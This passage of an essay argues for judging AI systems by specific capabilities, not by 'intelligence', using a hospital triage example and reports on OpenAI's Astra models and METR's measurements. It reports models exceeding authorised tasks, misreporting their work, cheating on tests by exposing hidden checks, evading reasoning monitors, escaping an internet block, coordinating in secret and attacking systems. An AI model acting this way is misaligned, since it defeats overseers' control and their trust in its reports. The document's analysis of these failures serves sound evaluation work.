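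Nurses working alone miss 12 per cent of emergencies, or 300 a year, and give false alarms for 10 per cent of the other patients. The hospital plans to let the program add patients to the urgent list but never remove them. The hospital can cope with false alarms for up to 18 per cent of non-urgent patients, which would mean 3,800 more a year at a cost of $760,000. The price of the program brings the total to $1.16 million, so the program must prevent at least 116 missed emergencies a year to pay for itself. That would leave 184 missed, or about 7.4 per cent of all emergencies, so the hospital sets its pass mark at 7 per cent.

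Only then does it run the program on the records of 20,000 past patients, including 1,000 emergencies. Scaled up to a full year, the results are:

| Who marks patients as urgent | Missed emergencies | False alarms | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 300 | 4,750 | $3.95 million |
| The program alone | 250 | 5,700 | $4.04 million |
| Nurses, with the program able to add patients | 100 | 8,550 | $3.11 million |

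The program is slightly better than the nurses at spotting emergencies, yet letting it decide alone would cost more than not buying it. Using the program alongside the nurses works best because it catches two-thirds of the emergencies they miss. Nobody could have learned this by settling whether the program is smarter than a nurse. Judging the options by the percentage of patients sorted correctly would also have misled the hospital, because the combination scores lowest on that measure, at 83 per cent.

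In the test, the nurses and the program together missed 40 of the 1,000 emergencies. The true miss rate is therefore probably between about 3 and 5.4 per cent, safely under the pass mark. If the hospital had tested only 100 emergencies and found 4 misses, the range would have been roughly 1.6 to 9.8 per cent, and the hospital should have kept testing.

One group of patients may gain nothing even if the average improves. Suppose 100 of the emergency patients needed an interpreter, and they accounted for 12 of the 40 misses. If nurses alone also missed 12 per cent of such patients, the program has not reduced misses for this group, and the hospital may help them more by hiring interpreters.

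People can reasonably object to the $10,000, but they don't need to agree on a figure. The combination is worth buying as long as preventing a missed emergency is worth more than $5,800.

Deciding what access to give the program is simpler. It has to read three kinds of information and write one word. It does not need to order drugs, discharge patients or reach the internet, so the hospital should not let it. These limits have almost no drawbacks and protect patients against failures that nobody thought to test for.

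Past records can't show how nurses will behave once they have the program. They may come to rely on it and stop looking for emergencies themselves, a habit known as automation bias. In the worst case, nurses would in effect leave every decision to the program, and the hospital would be paying more than before. The hospital can check for this by having nurses enter their own judgement before the program's answer appears, then tracking whether they start to miss more emergencies.

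The hospital also counts patients whom staff told to wait but who needed intensive care within a day. There should be about 8 a month if the program works as well as it did in the test, and about 15 if it performs only at the pass mark. The hospital could agree beforehand to turn the program off and investigate after any month with 15 or more. Chance alone would trigger this rule about once in three and a half years, while a rise in the miss rate to 10 per cent would trigger it in roughly nine months out of ten. The count will leave out some patients who go to another hospital, so the rule should err towards caution. Any new version of the program has to pass the test again.

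These steps would be the same whether the program were a page of rules or a language model, but the hospital would need many more test cases for a language model, including badly written notes. A doctor can read a page of rules and see what it does with a pulse of 180, but nobody can do that with a language model.

### What OpenAI decided about Astra

OpenAI's rules for dangerous models, which it calls its Preparedness Framework, work in a similar way. They use capability thresholds, stated levels of a specific ability at which the company requires extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model's launch, explains that a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

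- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from nothing more than a general goal.

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from twenty serious, more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws during the test. In assessments led by human experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

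Somebody could dispute whether Astra met the first condition, because one browser and one operating system aren't obviously "many" systems. OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the threshold. If that was a mistake, it was a fairly minor one, because the company added safeguards it may not have needed.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, then released it with different levels of access. Most customers would get a version that refuses dangerous requests. Only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber features, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). When OpenAI tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Because some requests still got through, OpenAI added separate programs that watch for misuse, and others that stop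 the model if it seems to be acting without permission. It warned customers that these programs would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, a problem similar to the hospital's false alarms.

*Path to Astra* doesn't mention AGI. OpenAI called Astra the world's most intelligent model at launch, but access to the cyber features didn't depend on that description or on Brockman's claim about AGI. Astra could break into the browser whether or not Brockman was right about AGI.

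OpenAI's next decision depended on different properties. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model's greater power was not the only problem. OpenAI had been trying to stop its models from giving up on difficult tasks, and had to weigh this persistence against the risk that they would do something unsafe or unauthorised.

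Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said that GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar", but press accounts of the decision not to release it give no figure for the bar. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model does what people intend) but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Honest reporting was one of the things GPT-6.1 had failed on. GPT-6.2 may well be better at it than GPT-6.1 was, but without a published pass mark an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI held the new model to the same standard or a lower one.

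OpenAI kept separate thresholds for different capabilities. It assessed GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and at the lower "High" level for both biology and chemistry and AI self-improvement. Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches High for self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside it, has the same levels for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, but doesn't reach High for self-improvement. A single verdict on whether each model was AGI would have hidden that difference.

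OpenAI has also had to reverse decisions. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped using its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work separately. Even so, on 20 September a model in training got round a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. A hospital that adopted the rule about fifteen patients would have the same weakness if nobody on duty had the authority to turn the program off.

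### Replacing "agentic AI" and "AI"

A buyer can't follow these steps if the seller's description doesn't reveal what the product does. *Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes this problem with "agentic AI", systems that plan and act over several steps with little supervision. The brief compares definitions from leading firms. All of them require some autonomy, but they differ on six other features, including memory, planning and learning from feedback, and on what counts as autonomy. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, whereas McKinsey suggests that a model that writes a sonnet on request is already a rudimentary agent.

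A defence ministry that orders "agentic capabilities" might therefore receive a chatbot, or a system that acts much more freely than it expected, and either seller could claim to have met the contract. CSIS wants buyers to ask six questions instead:

- Does the system suggest options, pass on information or carry out decisions?
- What may it start without a person's approval?
- Which people or other systems does it work with?
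- Who is responsible when it acts?
- How do earlier choices about its design and use shape what it produces?
- Which human routines does it disrupt?

Sellers would answer in a standard "capability sheet", and systems with more authority over important equipment would face harder tests.

The question about approval is probably the most valuable, because a buyer can check the answer. In the hospital, the difference between $4.04 million and $3.11 million came entirely from whether the program could overrule a nurse. The question about routines is much harder to answer before people have worked with a system for some months. CSIS also says that such systems lack "judgment" rather than intelligence, which replaces one disputed word with another, but its example is clear enough to test. A system may carry out a task perfectly without recognising that a change in local conditions has made the task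 a disastrous mistake. Testers can stage such a change and see whether the system stops.

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) want people to avoid the term "AI" when discussing a particular system or problem. They loosely group military systems by use, such as helping commanders decide, controlling weapons, supporting maintenance and doing paperwork, and argue that an objection to one group often doesn't apply to another. Automation bias, for example, is a serious worry with software that recommends targets but a much smaller one with software that drafts routine letters. They also ask writers to specify whether a system advises, recommends or acts.

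Wood and colleagues concede that law may need "AI" as an umbrella term to set its scope, and they adopt a working definition themselves. The word is hard to avoid even in their own paper, which uses "AI-DSS" for AI-enabled decision support systems, with a note that writers should be more specific as soon as they can. They also acknowledge a more important limit, that the type of system rarely determines whether a use is acceptable. The same image-recognition program could help a rescue team find stranded civilians or help a gunner find a target, which is a good reason to name the use before the technology.

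### METR's three answers for one model

A sceptic could say that this only replaces one dispute with another. People who stop asking whether a model is intelligent still have to ask whether it completed a task, and they can disagree about that too.

METR ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the problem. For example, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to check its work. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which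 Sol cheated.

| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

These counts suit different decisions. A company that wants working software should count cheating as failure, because a program that only appears to pass is useless to it. A security team that wants to know whether Sol could get round its controls should count some of the same attempts as successes, since finding a hidden answer takes skill. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

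The choice also matters more for some buyers than for others. If a firm's jobs resemble METR's tasks and take a person four hours, all three estimates suggest that Sol would complete at least half of them. If the jobs take forty hours, the first estimate suggests that Sol would complete fewer than half, and the other two suggest more than half.

METR considered none of the figures robust. It still judged that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That reasoning is sensible, but it is weaker than an independent measurement because OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

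Cheating was not the only problem. The Decoder reports that just five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take sixteen hours or more, so a few results can move the estimate for a strong model a long way. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, even though that model had no comparable problem with cheating in the published account. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who stresses that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

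More long tasks would narrow the range, but they would not make the tasks resemble real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites differences that METR itself lists: a computer can score every task automatically, a model never has to deal with other agents, resources are rarely short and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds that, in data from inside OpenAI and Google, models manage much shorter tasks in practice than the benchmarks suggest. At an 80 per cent success rate, Naam says, the length of task that OpenAI's models could handle in the company's own work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted.

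Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That goes a little far. A model that can't finish a tidy task is unlikely to finish a messy one of the same length, so a low score is informative even if a high one isn't.

### How far better tests can help

Psychologists have long had ways of checking construct validity, and AI researchers have begun to borrow them. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes several, which a hospital could apply to a published benchmark for triage programs:

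- *Face validity.* The questions look like triage decisions.
- *Content validity.* They cover every important kind of case, including children, strokes and overdoses.
- *Convergent validity.* Programs that do well on this benchmark also do well on other tests of triage.
- *Discriminant validity.* Scores don't follow tests of something else, such as reading, just as closely.
- *Criterion validity.* Scores predict an outcome that matters, such as how many emergencies a program misses in use.

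*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses a latent factor model to quantify convergent and discriminant validity. The simplest version treats each test score as the sum of an ability that related tests share and an error specific to that test. Suppose thirty programs take two triage tests and a reading test. If the triage tests correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.3 with the reading test, they probably share something besides reading. If all three correlate at 0.8, the triage tests may be measuring little more than how well a program reads notes.

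Tests of whether Astra stays within its limits do badly by this standard. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking problems and left tempting forbidden targets nearby. Sol went for those targets in 56 per cent of runs and Astra never did. But Mint reports that in a simulation, the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. Two models are too few for a correlation, but the opposite rankings suggest that "staying within limits" may not be one property. OpenAI focused on respect for restrictions when it trained Astra, and the model may have learned to avoid some kinds of forbidden target but not others. A buyer should ask which test is closer to what the model will be doing.

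As with Spearman's general factor, correlated scores don't prove that a single ability lies behind them. Nor do they show whether the shared ability is the one a buyer needs. To find out, the buyer has to compare scores with results on the job, much as the Supreme Court required of employers in *Griggs*. The hospital can do this within months because emergencies are common and doctors soon find out which ones they missed. A developer can't wait for a pandemic to find out whether its test of dangerous biological knowledge was valid. Better measurement therefore helps most with frequent, survivable failures and least with rare catastrophes. To prevent those catastrophes, a developer has to rely more on restricting access.

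Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Better scoring won't fix this, which is another reason to limit a model's access to tools, since it can't misuse tools it doesn't have.

METR has since tried to measure work that a computer can't score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the title of METR's November update that models' abilities in AI research are improving rapidly and "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new tests of AI, then asked its own researchers to score the designs, and the researchers found none of the designs useful.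 Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are closer to what researchers do, but the result depends on what METR's staff consider useful.

So the sceptic is right that the argument returns, but it is usually smaller. A second group of researchers could score the same designs, and the two groups could discuss any they scored differently. In the hospital, doctors may disagree over whether ten of the forty missed emergencies should count, because those patients had no symptoms when they reached the desk. The miss rate is 4 per cent if they count and about 3 per cent if they don't, and the program passes either way.

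### When it matters what kind of thing the system is

The seven steps protect people only from dangers that somebody put on the list or that the access limits happen to block. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents worked together for months before the attack on Hugging Face, leaving one another notes on a message board that employees didn't know about. Nobody would have thought to prohibit starting a message board in a specification. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now has a section on unintended communication between agents.

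If a model can do many things that nobody trained it for, the list of dangers is more likely to be incomplete, even when the intended use is narrow. Even if the hospital finds that a page of rules and a language model both miss 4 per cent of emergencies, it should restrict the language model more tightly and check the model's records for activity unrelated to triage, because the model can do a wider range of things. Testers can explore that range without deciding whether it amounts to general intelligence.

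What patients believe about the program can also matter, whether or not they are right. Some may stay away if they think an intelligent machine is deciding who gets treated. If 1 per cent of the hospital's patients, or 500 people, stayed away, about 25 of them would be emergencies. That is equal to an eighth of the 200 emergencies the program catches each year, and someone who never arrives may come to more harm than someone who waits too long. The hospital could ask patients about this before it starts using the program, then watch whether attendance falls. It should also tell them plainly that the program can move them up the queue but never down. Calling the program "intelligent" would tell them less and might encourage nurses to trust it too much.

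Moral status is the hardest case. A being has moral status if what happens to it matters for its own sake, which most people think is true of a dog but not of a toaster. If a triage program could suffer, using it might be wrong however many patients it saved, and counting missed emergencies would not reveal this. But intelligence is a poor guide to suffering. A mouse can suffer though it can't do triage, and an excellent triage program might feel nothing. Someone who thinks that having goals of one's own is enough for moral status, even without feelings, has more reason to ask what kind of mind a system has, but a high score on reasoning tests would not settle whether it has such goals.

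A hospital can't settle whether a language model is intelligent and shouldn't pretend to. If a page of rules catches as many emergencies as the model, the hospital can avoid the question by choosing the rules.
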